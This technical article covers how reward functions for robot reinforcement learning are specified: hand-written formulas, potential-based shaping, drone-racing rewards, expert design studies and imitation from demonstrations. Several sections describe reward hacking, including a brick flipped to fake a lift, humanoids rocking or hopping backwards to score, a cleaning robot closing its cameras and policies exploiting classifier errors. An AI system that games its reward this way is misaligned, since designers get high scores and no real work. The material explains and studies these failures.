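# Specifying rewards for robots: hand-written reward functions, demonstrations and feedback from foundation models

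## What a robot's reward function is and why it is hard to specify

A reward function is a rule that assigns a numerical score to a robot's behaviour. In reinforcement learning (RL), a robot attempts a task many times, and a training algorithm adjusts its behaviour to raise the score. The algorithm has no other measure of success, so if the rule scores the wrong behaviour highly, the robot learns that behaviour. Engineers have mostly written these rules by hand, a new one for each task, but they can also derive them from recordings of people doing the task. More recently they have turned to foundation models, large models pretrained on broad data and reused for many purposes. Such a model can write the rule as computer code or evaluate the robot's behaviour from images or video.

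For example, a robot arm in front of a cabinet with several drawers is told to "open the middle drawer". *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used this task both in simulation and on a physical robot. In simulation, an attempt succeeds if the middle drawer ends at least 54 millimetres open.

### The objective

The state is the full condition of the robot and its surroundings at one moment, including the arm's joint angles, the gripper's position and how far out each drawer is. A physical robot cannot access most of this directly, so it relies on observations such as camera images and joint readings. The policy is the learned rule that maps what the robot senses to what it does next, and a rollout is one recorded attempt at the task by a policy. In Luo and colleagues' simulation, a rollout lasts 300 control steps and the policy chooses a new short sequence of movements every four steps,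 so it makes 75 decisions per rollout.

Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, write the aim of reinforcement learning as finding the policy with the largest value of

V = E[ Σₜ γᵗ rₜ ] = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

Here rₜ is the reward at step t. The sum inside the brackets is the discounted return of a single rollout, and E is the average over all rollouts the policy might produce. The discount factor γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1, makes later rewards count for less. Luo and colleagues set it to 0.999, so a reward of 1 at the last of the 75 decisions still counts for about 0.93. At γ = 0.9 the same reward would count for 0.0004, so a drawer that opened late would add almost nothing to the return.

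Lee and colleagues add the condition to this formula that the designer must choose a reward for which the policy with the highest V does the intended job. Most of the trouble with rewards comes from this condition. A reward can look sensible on typical attempts and still fail to meet it.

### Sparse and dense rewards

A sparse reward arrives only at the end of an attempt or on success, while a dense reward arrives at every step. Luo and colleagues wrote both kinds for the middle drawer. Let d be the drawer's opening in millimetres and let Φ(d) be d/54, capped at 1. Their sparse version gives zero for the first 74 decisions and Φ of the final opening at the 75th. Their dense version gives the change in Φ at each decision, Φ(dₜ₊₁) − Φ(dₜ). If the robot pulls a closed drawer out to 27 millimetres and stops there, both versions add up to 0.5 before discounting. But the dense reward arrives while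 the drawer is moving, and it turns negative if the robot pushes the drawer back in. With the sparse reward, the algorithm has to work out which of the 75 decisions mattered.

A worse problem with sparse rewards is that a policy that never succeeds never receives one. *Beyond Imitation* (2026), a paper on combining simulated practice with real demonstrations, describes a general-purpose robot policy trained by RL on a pick-and-place task without first learning the task from examples. Its reward was 0.2 for a grasp, 1 for a correct placement, and zero at nearly every other step. The policy's success rate stayed near zero through several million steps of simulated interaction. The paper attributes the failure to the missing examples, which fits because without competent attempts there was almost nothing to reward.

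Once a policy succeeds some of the time, a sparse reward can be enough. Luo and colleagues started with a policy that opened the right drawer in 23% of attempts. Its success rate rose by 19 percentage points in one training run with the sparse, end-of-attempt reward, and by an average of 13 points over three runs with the dense reward. A single run can't establish that the sparse reward is better, but it shows that the policy could learn the task with it.

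Designers often add rewards for intermediate steps, such as getting the gripper near the handle. This is called reward shaping, and it can change which behaviour scores best unless the added terms take a particular mathematical form.

### What each approach supplies for the drawer

The hand-written approach supplies a formula. The one in *Beyond Imitation* for opening a drawer is short:

r = [1 − tanh(5 × distance from gripper to handle)] + 2 × (fraction open)

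The first term rises smoothly as the gripper approaches. With distances in metres, it is about 0.24 at 20 centimetres and 0.90 at 2 centimetres. The second term grows as the drawer comes out, and the formula adds a success reward of 5 when the drawer passes about 90% of its range. Every input to the formula is a measured quantity that a simulator provides without extra work. Given a description of the task and the simulator's source code, a language model can write the same sort of formula in a few lines of Python.

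In the second approach, a person records, say, fifty openings. The person steers the arm by remote control (teleoperation) while the computer logs the camera images and the commands. These recordings, called demonstrations, don't include scores. *Beyond Imitation* used 20 to 50 demonstrations for each of its main tasks.

A vision-language model (VLM) is a foundation model that takes images or video together with text. To get a reward from one, the designer supplies only the instruction and a video of the attempt. Luo and colleagues gave a VLM the instruction "open the middle drawer" and eight frames from a camera facing the scene, and used the model's estimated probability of success as the reward. Lee and colleagues asked for a grade from 1 (no relevant change) to 5 (every requirement met).

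People use demonstrations in two different ways. One is imitation learning, which has no reward function. The algorithm takes a moment from a recording, has the policy predict the next few actions, measures how far the prediction is from what the person did, and adjusts the policy to shrink the gap. It doesn't check whether the drawer opened. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) notes that leading robot systems have largely relied on imitation because demonstrations are usually simpler to collect, and that the number and quality of the demonstrations then limit the systems' performance.

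The alternative is to infer a reward from the recordings and then train against it. Inverse reinforcement learning, the classic method, assumes that the person was maximising some unknown reward and tries to work out what that reward was. *Improving user specifications for robot behavior through active preference learning* (Wilde, Blidaru and colleagues, 2020) describes the common form, in which the reward is a weighted sum of features chosen in advance and the algorithm learns the weights. The robot can then practise and receive a score even for actions the person never demonstrated. In practice, the approaches are combined. One of Luo and colleagues' starting policies had learned from 167 drawer demonstrations before any reward was used.

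These ideas appeared in roughly the order above. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) recount in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* that before foundation models, each task or domain had its own reward. Engineers specified it by hand or computed it from geometry, or an algorithm learned it from demonstrations, people's preferences between attempts, or examples of success. The first rewards based on foundation models scored how well a camera image matched a text description or a demonstration. Later models trained directly on robot data. According to the survey, which covers 114 methods, the motive for this shift is that robot policies are now general enough to attempt many tasks, and each new task adds to the work of writing rewards.

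### Easy to recognise, hard to measure

Anyone looking at a cabinet can see whether its middle drawer is open. Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, observed that people often find it easier to say whether an outcome is a success than to write a program that decides it. In a simulator the program is trivial, because the simulator stores how far each drawer is open. With a real cabinet, somebody has to fit a sensor or build a vision system that finds the drawer in the image and estimates how far out it is. Singh and colleagues list earlier projects that used thermal cameras to track liquids, motion capture to track objects and accelerometers to detect the state of a door. Every new task needs its own instruments, and the robot cannot learn in places that lack them.

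Even when the relevant quantity can be measured, the reward is hard to specify. *Multi-skill Mobile Manipulation for Object Rearrangement* (2022) defines a drawer task for a simulated mobile robot, and the definition has to list failures that a person would know to avoid without being told: gripping the wrong handle, letting the handle slip out of the gripper, letting go too early, letting the drawer close again after opening it, and opening it too fast. Someone also has to choose the weights and thresholds in a reward. The drawer reward in *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint* (2025) adds up six weighted terms, including the placement of each finger around the handle and a penalty for large movements, and then adds bonuses when the drawer reaches each of three different openings.

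A person can watch and score every attempt in a short training run, but this is hard to do in larger studies. Lee and colleagues trained a real robot arm to pull out a drawer with a human giving the reward. Training took 6,000 steps in attempts of at most 70 steps, so the person judged at least 86 attempts. In *CriticHack*, a single training run takes 5,040 attempts, and the study needed dozens of runs.

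Success can also be hard to recognise. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a benchmark of automated reward-writing methods, two of the authors rated videos of trained policies for task completion. Their ratings correlated with the benchmark's own scores at 0.78 on Meta-World, a set of simulated table-top tasks, but at only 0.36 on simulated personal care and 0.26 on humanoid robots. The study had only two raters, but a plausible explanation is that success in the last two settings depends on things like contact force and forward speed, which are hard to judge from video. One policy for scratching a patient's itch scored well even though it at one point pressed on the arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, about the weight of 300 kilograms.

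### Right on ordinary behaviour, wrong on trained behaviour

The second difficulty, which would remain even with perfect sensors, is that the rule a designer writes down, or a model learns, is only a proxy for the true reward, which would capture the designer's intent exactly. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking, in which optimising an imperfect proxy leads to poor performance on the true reward. For a single rollout, it is more useful to define reward hacking as behaviour that scores well on the proxy but fails the intended task.

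In the drawer formula above, for example, the score rises during a normal opening as the gripper approaches and again as the drawer slides out, as it should. But suppose the attempt ended as soon as the robot received the success reward of 5. A policy that held the drawer at 89% open would collect nearly 1.8 per step from the opening term alone, so with little discounting, three such steps would be worth more than finishing. This problem is hypothetical, since the policies in *Beyond Imitation* did learn to open drawers. Still, no recording of a person opening a drawer would reveal it, because people don't stop at 89% and wait.

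Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, build their definition on this gap. A reward counts as a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward over the states and actions visited by a base policy, which stands for ordinary behaviour. Hacking has occurred if a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy did. Their traffic example uses average vehicle speed as a proxy for short commutes, and the two correlate under normal driving. In their simulation, the correlation broke down once RL had optimised the proxy, and the true reward fell below its starting level. The definition covers both hand-written and learned rewards, and it sensibly excludes a reward that was never related to the task. It is also strict, because a policy that opens both the right drawer and the wrong drawer more often may still earn more true reward than its base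 policy and so not count as hacking, even though each high-scoring attempt on the wrong drawer is a hack in the ordinary sense.

Skalse and colleagues call a proxy reward unhackable if raising its expected return can never lower the expected true return. They prove that, over the set of all stochastic policies (policies that may choose actions at random), this holds only if one of the two rewards is constant, and a robot can learn nothing from a constant reward. The theorem therefore rules out a useful proxy that is guaranteed to be safe for every policy. However, the set of all stochastic policies includes many that no training run would reach, and useful unhackable pairs of proxy and true reward do exist for some restricted sets of policies.

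*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) retells an early example from the AI safety literature, a 2016 thought experiment in which a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess closes its cameras. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports measurements from two scripted humanoid controllers, which earned at least 75% of the reward on humanoid movement tasks by hopping while facing backwards or by rocking in place. Learned rewards have the same weakness. Singh and colleagues describe policies that reach states unlike anything in a success classifier's training data, where the classifier wrongly reports success. Training makes such errors more likely to matter because it steers the policy towards whatever scores highest, including false positives.

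Making a reward easier to learn from tends to make it match the goal less closely, and vice versa. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes this trade-off between shaped rewards, which are easier to learn from but may pull the policy away from the goal, and a reward given only for completing the task, which matches the goal but can be too sparse to learn from.

### Three yardsticks

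A fair comparison of reward sources has to assess performance, resources and reliability separately. Performance is the success rate of the best policy trained with a given source. It has to be measured with a ground-truth reward, based on simulator state or a human judge, because a policy that hacks its training reward would score well on that reward even if it failed the task. Resources include the engineer's time, the hours spent steering robots or labelling videos, any added sensors, and computing. These are hard to compare with one another because a day of teleoperation needs a person and a robot, while simulated training can run unattended.

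A reward's reliability depends on how well its scores agree with the ground truth on rollouts it wasn't used to produce, and on whether they still agree after a policy has been trained to maximize them. A reward can pass the first test but fail the second. Liang and colleagues point out that how accurate a reward must be depends on its use. To pick the best of several finished attempts, it only has to rank them correctly. When it is used to train a policy, the training algorithm searches for high scores and can exploit any error in the reward.

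## The case for writing the reward by hand

Robots tend to learn behaviour that exploits errors in their reward, so engineers who write rewards by hand want to be able to find those errors first. A formula gives the same state the same score every time. A person can read it, work out which behaviour it favours, and change one line if the robot learns something odd. A simulator can also provide every input the formula needs.

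An engineer can make the limits in a reward formula as exact as they like. In *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026), one term penalises a humanoid for landing on a foot with more than 1,100 newtons of force. Another penalises vertical foot speeds above 1.5 metres per second within 10 centimetres of the ground. The force penalty grows with the square of the excess. A landing at 1,000 newtons therefore incurs no penalty, and one at 1,200 incurs four times the penalty of one at 1,150, which is a finer distinction than anyone could make from video.

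Formulas also take little compute to evaluate. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) trained a racing drone on 100 million simulated steps in 50 minutes on one workstation. That is about 33,000 rewards per second, including the time spent on physics simulation and policy updates. The reward used the drone's exact position, which was available only in simulation. This didn't matter on the real track, because the reward is used only in training, and the physical drone flew using its own camera and motion sensors.

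### A walking reward, term by term

The four-legged robot in *Isaac Sim-to-Real* (2026) learned to walk at a commanded speed. Its reward is a weighted sum of fourteen terms, five that add to the score and nine that subtract from it.

| Term | What it measures | Weight | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear velocity | exp(−error) in horizontal velocity | 5.0 | Standing still, or walking at the wrong speed |
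| Angular velocity | exp(−error/2) in turning rate | 5.0 | Veering off, or ignoring a command to turn |
| Gait | Product of scores for two pairs of feet that should move together and four pairs that should alternate | 10.0 | Hopping and irregular steps |
| Feet air time | Time each foot spends in the air, minus 0.175 s | 5.0 | Shuffling |
| Foot clearance | Exponential score for foot height, relative to 0.08 m | 5.0 | Dragging the feet and tripping |
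| Action smoothness | Change in the policy's command since the last step | −1.5 | Jerking and vibration |
| Air time variance | Differences in air time between feet | −1.0 | Limping |
| Base motion | Speed at which the body rolls and pitches | −2.0 | Rocking |
| Base orientation | Tilt of the body | −5.0 | Leaning |
| Foot slippage | Speed of feet that are touching the ground | −1.0 | Skating |
| Foot force | Sum of squared forces on the feet | −0.00002 | Stamping |
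| Joint torque | Torque at the joints | −0.0005 | Straining the motors |
| Joint acceleration | Acceleration of the joints | −0.0002 | Sudden jolts |
| Joint velocity | Speed of the joints | −0.015 | Flailing |

Only the two velocity terms describe the task, while the other twelve describe how a robot should walk. Most of the twelve are there because a simulated robot can follow a speed command in ways that would look absurd or break the hardware. *Multi-Domain Motion Embedding* (2025), which trains humanoids to copy movements, gives similar reasons for its gait terms. Its air-time reward encourages proper steps over shuffling, and other terms discourage sliding feet, an overly wide stance and tilted soles.

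The weights are hard to compare by eye because the quantities have different units. The foot-force weight is only 0.00002, but a single foot pressing down with 200 newtons subtracts 200² × 0.00002 = 0.8 points per step. A robot that walks half a metre per second too slowly loses about 2 points, since the velocity term falls from 5 to 5 × exp(−0.5), or 3.0. Because this term decays exponentially, a robot that stands still when the command is 1 metre per second still gets 1.8 of the 5 points. It also avoids nearly every penalty, so penalties that are too heavy can make standing still the best policy. The gait term is a product of six factors, so if one drops to 0.1 while the others stay at 1, the term falls from 10 points to 1.

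A formula like this can be reused on another robot, but most of its weights have to change. *Towards Miniature Humanoid Tele-Loco-Manipulation Using Virtual Reality and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses sixteen terms for a small two-legged robot, and eleven of them also appear in the quadruped's reward. Only the penalties for rocking and leaning have the same weight in both. The humanoid's gait weight is 0.75, compared with 10 for the quadruped, and its foot clearance is 4 centimetres, compared with 8. The humanoid's reward also has two penalties with a weight of 10, one for pushing a joint past its limit and one for contacts with the arms, body or head.

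### Drones that beat champions

The best-known physical results come from drone racing. Kaufmann and colleagues' drone, Swift, trained on a reward with four parts:

r = progress + perception + smoothness − crash

The progress part of Swift's reward measures how much closer the drone got to the next gate in one step. The perception part rewards pointing the camera at that gate, the smoothness part discourages abrupt commands, and a crash subtracts 5 points and ends the attempt. In 2022 Swift won 15 of 25 races against three human champions and set the fastest time by half a second. The reward didn't account for the other drone, and Swift couldn't sense it. Four of Swift's ten losses came from collisions with the opponent.

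Two of the same researchers worked on a successor that deals with this. Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, let the drone observe its rivals, trained it against a varied pool of them, and added two terms to the reward:

r = (dₜ₋₁ − dₜ) − 0.005‖ω‖ − proximity penalty + 0.01 × (N − rank + 1)/N

Here d is the distance to the next gate in metres, ω is the drone's rotation speed, and N is the number of racers. The sizes of the terms show the engineers' priorities. A drone flying at 20 metres per second and making 50 decisions a second earns about 0.4 points of progress per decision, but only 0.01 for holding first place. The proximity penalty applies when the nearest rival is within 20 centimetres. At 20 metres per second, the penalty rises from about 0.001 at that distance to 1.2 at 10 centimetres, where the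 simulator counts a collision. A near miss can therefore cancel three decisions' worth of progress. A collision brings a further penalty and usually ends the attempt.

In solo time trials, the trained drone flew three laps in 16.065 seconds, against 17.109 for Marvin Schaepper, a five-time Swiss champion who had also raced Swift. In five one-on-one races, the drone completed every lap, while Schaepper crashed after 53% of the race on average. However, the drone had a sensing advantage, since 42 motion-capture cameras gave it every drone's position and Schaepper had only a video feed. Its best single lap from a flying start was also only slightly faster, at 5.10 seconds against Schaepper's 5.19.

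The proximity coefficient also shows what engineers mean by a correctable reward. When Geles and colleagues lowered it, the drones flew faster and crashed more, and when they raised it, the drones flew more slowly and finished more often. They chose a value at which four drones racing together completed over 89% of the course. The safer flying also depended heavily on the choice of training opponents.

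*MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes a drone from Delft University of Technology that raced without motion capture, using a single onboard camera. It won a competition in Abu Dhabi in April 2025, reaching 28.23 metres per second and completing the two-lap course in 16.56 seconds. It knocked out three human world champions. None of them recorded a finishing time in their heat against it, though in the final the autonomous drone didn't record one either. The reward again combined progress through the gates with penalties for crashing and for looking away from the gates. During the competition, the team trained several policies with different reward weights and different amounts of randomness in the simulator. The most cautious policy succeeded in 88% of 43 flights but took about 23 seconds, and the team raced the faster ones against the humans.

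These results show that a hand-written reward can be good enough for world-class performance on a physical robot. But racing suits the method unusually well, because progress along a known track is easy to measure and is almost the same as the goal.

### Adding hints without changing the goal

Most tasks need shaping, the extra rewards for intermediate steps. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out how to add them without changing which behaviour scores best. The designer chooses a potential Φ, a function that gives every state a number, with higher numbers for more promising states. When the robot moves from state s to state s′, it receives an extra reward of

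F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Over an attempt that passes through states s₀, s₁, … and ends in s_T, the discounted extra rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential between the first and last states appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. If the designer sets the potential to zero at the end of every attempt, only −Φ(s₀) remains, which depends only on where the robot started. Every policy's return therefore shifts by the same amount, and the best policy stays the same.

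To see what goes wrong otherwise, suppose a gripper starts 20 centimetres from a drawer's handle and can move 10 centimetres per decision. An attempt lasts up to 75 decisions, opening the drawer earns 100 points and ends the attempt, and γ is 0.99. The designer adds a naive bonus of 1 point for each centimetre the gripper moves closer to the handle, with no deduction for moving away.

An arm that goes straight to the handle and opens the drawer on its tenth decision earns 10 + 9.9 from the bonus and 100 × 0.99⁹ = 91.4 for the drawer, or about 111 in total. An arm that repeatedly moves 10 centimetres toward the drawer and 10 centimetres away, without ever touching it, earns 10 points on every other decision. Over 75 decisions it earns about 268 after discounting, more than twice as much as the arm that opens the drawer straight away. Even an arm that does open the drawer scores best if it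 moves back and forth until time has almost run out.

If the designer instead uses the potential Φ = 20 − distance in centimetres, moving in earns 0.99 × 10 − 0 = 9.9. Moving back out earns 0.99 × 0 − 10 = −10, which discounts to −9.9 because it comes one decision later. The round trip is therefore worth zero, the same as not moving. The extra rewards also cancel over the whole attempt for the arm that opens the drawer, so it earns the 91.4 points for the drawer, while waving earns 0.

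A bonus that always adds up to zero can still help because of when it arrives. The first movement towards the handle earns 9.9 points immediately, long before the robot has ever opened a drawer. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* makes this precise for algorithms that learn a Q-value, an estimate of the future return from taking a given action in a given state. A learner that receives the shaping rewards makes the same updates as one that receives none but starts with the potential added to its Q-values. In effect, the potential is an initial guess about which states are good, which the learner can correct with experience.

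*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves a converse. Unless the designer knows more about the environment, any addition that is neither potential-based nor a rescaling of the original reward can make a worse policy optimal in some environment. Ng and colleagues traced several well-known shaping failures to bonuses that weren't potential-based.

The guarantee covers only the best possible policy, which training may not find. If the original reward is wrong, the shaped one is equally wrong. Designers also often want to change which policy is best. The torque and stamping penalties in the quadruped's reward don't have the potential form, and they are there so that the fastest way of following a command is no longer the best one. For terms like these, the designer has to rely on judgement and testing.

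### The flipped brick

*Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (Popov, Heess and colleagues, 2017) describes a classic case of that judgement failing. A simulated robot arm had 7.5 seconds to pick up a Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. The arm learned nothing when it was rewarded only for a finished stack, so the researchers added smaller rewards for intermediate steps. It earned 0.125 points for getting its fingers around the brick and 0.25 for having the brick at least 3 centimetres above the table, which they reasoned was possible only if the arm was holding it. A finished stack earned 1 point, and further terms rose smoothly as the fingers neared the first brick and as the first brick neared the second.

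With one version of the reward, the arm flipped the brick over instead of grasping it. The formula measured from the wrong point on the brick, and flipping presumably raised that point high enough to count as a lift. With another, it grasped the brick in a way that made stacking impossible. With a third, it picked up the brick but didn't stack it, because it would have lost the grasping reward before the stacking reward began.

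Popov and colleagues fixed these problems, and the final policy stacked the bricks in 95.5% of 1,000 trials from random starting positions. In defense of formulas, each failure was easy to see and had a cause that somebody could identify and correct. But nobody foresaw the failures, even though the task involved only two bricks and the reward had only a handful of terms. Popov and colleagues warned that a small mistake in a shaping reward can make learning fail completely.

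### How experts write rewards

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues studied whether such mistakes are typical. They first surveyed 24 RL practitioners, 92% of whom had designed their latest reward by trial and error. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) had reported the same practice in research on self-driving cars, where all eight teams that described their process had adjusted the reward by hand until the car drove acceptably.

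Booth and colleagues then watched 30 people with RL training, mostly graduate students, design a reward during a one-hour session. The task was a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent had to spend as many of its 200 steps as possible not hungry, but it could eat only when it wasn't thirsty, and it became thirsty at random. The reward was four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Participants could test as many versions as they had time for, and they tried about four on average.

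Even so, 53% submitted a reward whose best policy failed the task in at least one layout of the grid. Most of the rewards worked when the food and water were in neighbouring corners, but fewer than half worked when they were in opposite ones. One participant gave 1 point for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for being thirsty but not hungry, and −1 for being both. With this reward, the best policy is to stand at the water and drink forever, even though the reward's ranking of the four situations looks reasonable. Drinking earns 0.3 points at every step, and an agent that leaves to find food may become thirsty on the way and lose points.

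About 83% of the participants chose numbers by judging how good each situation was, whereas an RL algorithm maximises the sum of rewards over the whole attempt. Booth and colleagues identify this mismatch as the main cause of the bad rewards. Only 30% of participants commented on how rewards would accumulate. This weakens the claim that people can check a formula by reading it, since these participants could read all four numbers and still overlooked how they would add up.

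Booth and colleagues found a second problem, which they call overfitting. Of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layouts, 15 had earlier dropped a reward that did much better with some other standard algorithm. In a separate experiment, the researchers ranked 5,196 rewards by how well agents trained on them did the task, once with a discount factor of 0.99 and once with 0.8. The two rankings were almost uncorrelated (rank correlation 0.07, where 1 means identical rankings). A reward that an engineer has tuned until it works may therefore work only with the settings used for tuning.

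The sessions were short and the grid was artificial, and an engineer with weeks to spend and videos of the robot would catch an agent that only drank. But a real robot's reward may have fourteen terms instead of four numbers, and outsiders will find it hard to check a reward they can't see. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* examined ten self-driving papers, and only one fully specified its reward, discount factor, time step and conditions for ending an attempt.

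### Tasks with nothing to measure

For some tasks, a reward is hard to write even before anyone chooses its weights, because the state is hard to describe and measure. A drawer's state is one number, and a brick's is six, three for position and three for orientation. A towel can bend anywhere, so describing its shape takes hundreds or thousands of points. As a real robot folds the towel in front of a camera, the layers hide more and more of those points.

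An engineer could reward a smaller distance between matching corners, but the corners can meet while the middle is bunched up. A correct fold can also have either the left or the right half on top. Each case needs another term, and each term needs a measurement that the camera image doesn't directly provide. A language model could write the formula, but its code would need the same measurements. Popov and colleagues noted that a real robot would need extra equipment to locate even rigid bricks.

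A simulator tracks every point of the towel, so the obvious solution is to train in simulation. This worked for the drones. Engineers can model a drone's motion well and correct the model with flight data. With cloth, the result depends on how realistically the simulated towel creases, slides and sticks to itself.

### Shorter formulas and hard limits

Defenders of hand-written rewards accept much of this criticism and conclude that engineers should write less. One way is to reward only success and help the robot start learning by other means. In the same Lego task, Popov and colleagues began each attempt at a random point along a successful run by an already trained policy, so that the arm was often close to finishing. The arm then learned the task from the reward for a finished stack alone, within a million steps in every training run. This method requires a policy or a person that can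 already do the task.

Drones can learn to race from an even simpler reward. In *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing* (2025), two simulated drones raced each other for a sparse reward for winning, with no reward for flying fast. They learned agile flight and racing tactics, and the policies worked on real drones without further training. Competition probably makes a sparse reward easier to learn from, because one drone can win even when both fly badly. A simple reward also did well in Booth and colleagues' grid, where the plain success measure was the best of 107 rewards for two of the four algorithms they tested, though 97% of the participants had added something to it.

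Hard limits can replace some of the penalties. A policy will still learn a penalised behaviour if that behaviour earns more reward than the penalty subtracts. In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) instead ended the attempt as soon as any part of a humanoid other than its feet touched the ground. But if the penalties made the average reward per step negative, the robot would score best by falling over at once, since that ends the attempt. Their reward includes a small bonus for every step on which the robot hasn't fallen, and they phased in the penalties as the robot learned to stay up longer.

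Seo and colleagues also kept the formula short, using fewer than ten terms when, by their account, humanoid rewards often have more than 20. The terms cover the commanded speed and turning rate, foot height, posture, the position of the feet, an upright torso, smooth commands and the reward for staying up. With nearly the same terms, two humanoid models learned in 15 minutes on a single graphics card to walk over rough ground while being pushed. Training that fast makes trial and error much easier, since an engineer can see the result of a change within the hour. The experiments compared training algorithms, not rewards of different lengths, so they show that a short reward is enough but not that it is better.

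The shortest rewards come from work in which the robot follows a reference motion. *OmniRetarget* (2025) describes reward engineering as often the main difficulty in training humanoids and calls tuning extra terms "tedious and fragile". Its reward has five terms, with weights taken unchanged from an earlier project, and the trained policies transferred to a real robot. Five terms are enough because the reference motion already specifies almost entirely how the robot should move, so the reward mostly has to measure how far the robot strays from it.

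## The case for learning from demonstrations

A reference motion is a demonstration, and it can replace most of a reward formula because people can show a robot things they would struggle to write down. It is hard to write a formula for a neatly folded towel, but almost anyone can fold one. A recording also captures choices nobody has to explain, such as where to grip the cloth and when to let go. Supporters of demonstrations can also point out that the most general manipulation policies, which handle many tasks in unfamiliar rooms and sometimes on unfamiliar robots, have learned mostly by imitation.

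### Policies trained on recordings

The company Physical Intelligence has developed a series of these policies, named with the Greek letter π. They are vision-language-action models, which extend a VLM so that it outputs robot movements as well as text. The researchers trained *π0.5* (2025) on about 400 hours of recordings of mobile robots doing housework in about 100 homes, plus data from other robots and from the web. The policy then put away dishes, laundry and loose items in three homes that weren't in the training data.

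The researchers also trained versions of the policy on recordings from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations, keeping the number of distinct training samples the same. Performance in unfamiliar rooms generally rose with the number of locations. The policy trained on 104 locations did about as well as one trained on recordings from the test rooms. Policies trained without the data from other robots and the web did much worse, even when their training included recordings from the test rooms.

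*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later model that often succeeds more than 90% of the time on tasks in its training data. On new tasks, or familiar tasks on a new robot, it succeeds 60–80% of the time. In one test it folded shirts with a pair of large industrial arms, although the training data contained no recordings of those arms folding laundry. It succeeded in 80% of attempts, compared with 80.6% for ten expert operators who had also never folded a shirt with those arms. The operators would presumably have improved with practice, but the policy had clearly learned more than one robot's movements. The people in its training data tilted the gripper to pick up cloth, while the policy lowered the grippers vertically, which suited the larger arms better.

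The company Generalist collected most of its data without robots. For *GEN-1* (2026), it pretrained a model on over half a million hours of recordings from low-cost devices that people wore while doing physical activities. The model then needed about one hour of robot data for each task. It averaged 99% success at servicing robot vacuums, folding boxes and packing phones, compared with 64% for the company's previous model and 19% for a version of that model without pretraining. GEN-1 doesn't reach 99% on every task the company has tried.

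Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* describes a model that can learn a short, simple task from one demonstration lasting 3 to 12 seconds. The model succeeded 59% of the time with no further training, and 83% after ten small training updates on five minutes of data per task.

Demonstrations are also becoming the usual way to teach such a model a new task. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) announced a service in which customers upload data from their own robots and the company's servers adapt a model to it, without the customer having to write a reward.

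However, neither π0.7 nor GEN-1 is a pure test of imitation. π0.7's training data included attempts by earlier policies trained with RL, and Generalist lists RL among the methods it used for GEN-1.

### Behaviour cloning

The simplest form of imitation learning, training a policy to predict the recorded actions, is called behaviour cloning. It looks for the policy π that maximises

E[ log π(a | o) ]

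where o is an observation, a is the action the person took, and E is the average over all the recorded moments. If a robot had a short list of actions to choose from, a policy that always gave the person's action a probability of 0.5 would score log 0.5 = −0.69. One that gave it 0.9 would score −0.11.

People do the same task in different ways, which causes a problem for policies that make a single best guess. If people fold a towel from the left in half the recordings and from the right in the other half, averaging the two movements sends the gripper to the middle, where nobody moved it. π0.5 and π0.7 use flow matching, which refines random numbers in a few steps into one plausible sequence of movements. The result can be either fold, but is rarely a blend of the two.

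### How small errors compound

A cloned policy learns only from situations the demonstrators encountered. A small mistake may take it into a situation the demonstrations don't cover, where it is more likely to make another.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, set out how bad this can get. Let T be the number of steps in a task, each with a cost between 0 and 1. Let ε be the probability that the policy chooses a different action from the expert, measured on the situations in the expert's demonstrations. Behaviour cloning then guarantees only that the policy's total cost exceeds the expert's by at most

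T²ε

If ε is instead measured on the situations that the policy itself gets into, the bound becomes

uTε

where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards.

If ε = 0.01 and T = 100, the first bound is 100² × 0.01 = 100. This guarantees nothing, because 100 is already the maximum possible total over 100 steps. With u = 1, the second bound is 1 × 100 × 0.01 = 1.

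Suppose a policy has a 1% chance of making a mistake at each step and loses 1 point for each mistake. If it can't recover from its first mistake, it also loses 1 point at every remaining step. Over 100 steps, it has a 63% chance of making at least one mistake, and its expected penalty is about 37 points. A policy that recovers immediately from each mistake has an expected penalty of 1 point. Doubling the length of the task roughly triples the first policy's expected penalty, to about 114 points, but only doubles the second's, to 2.

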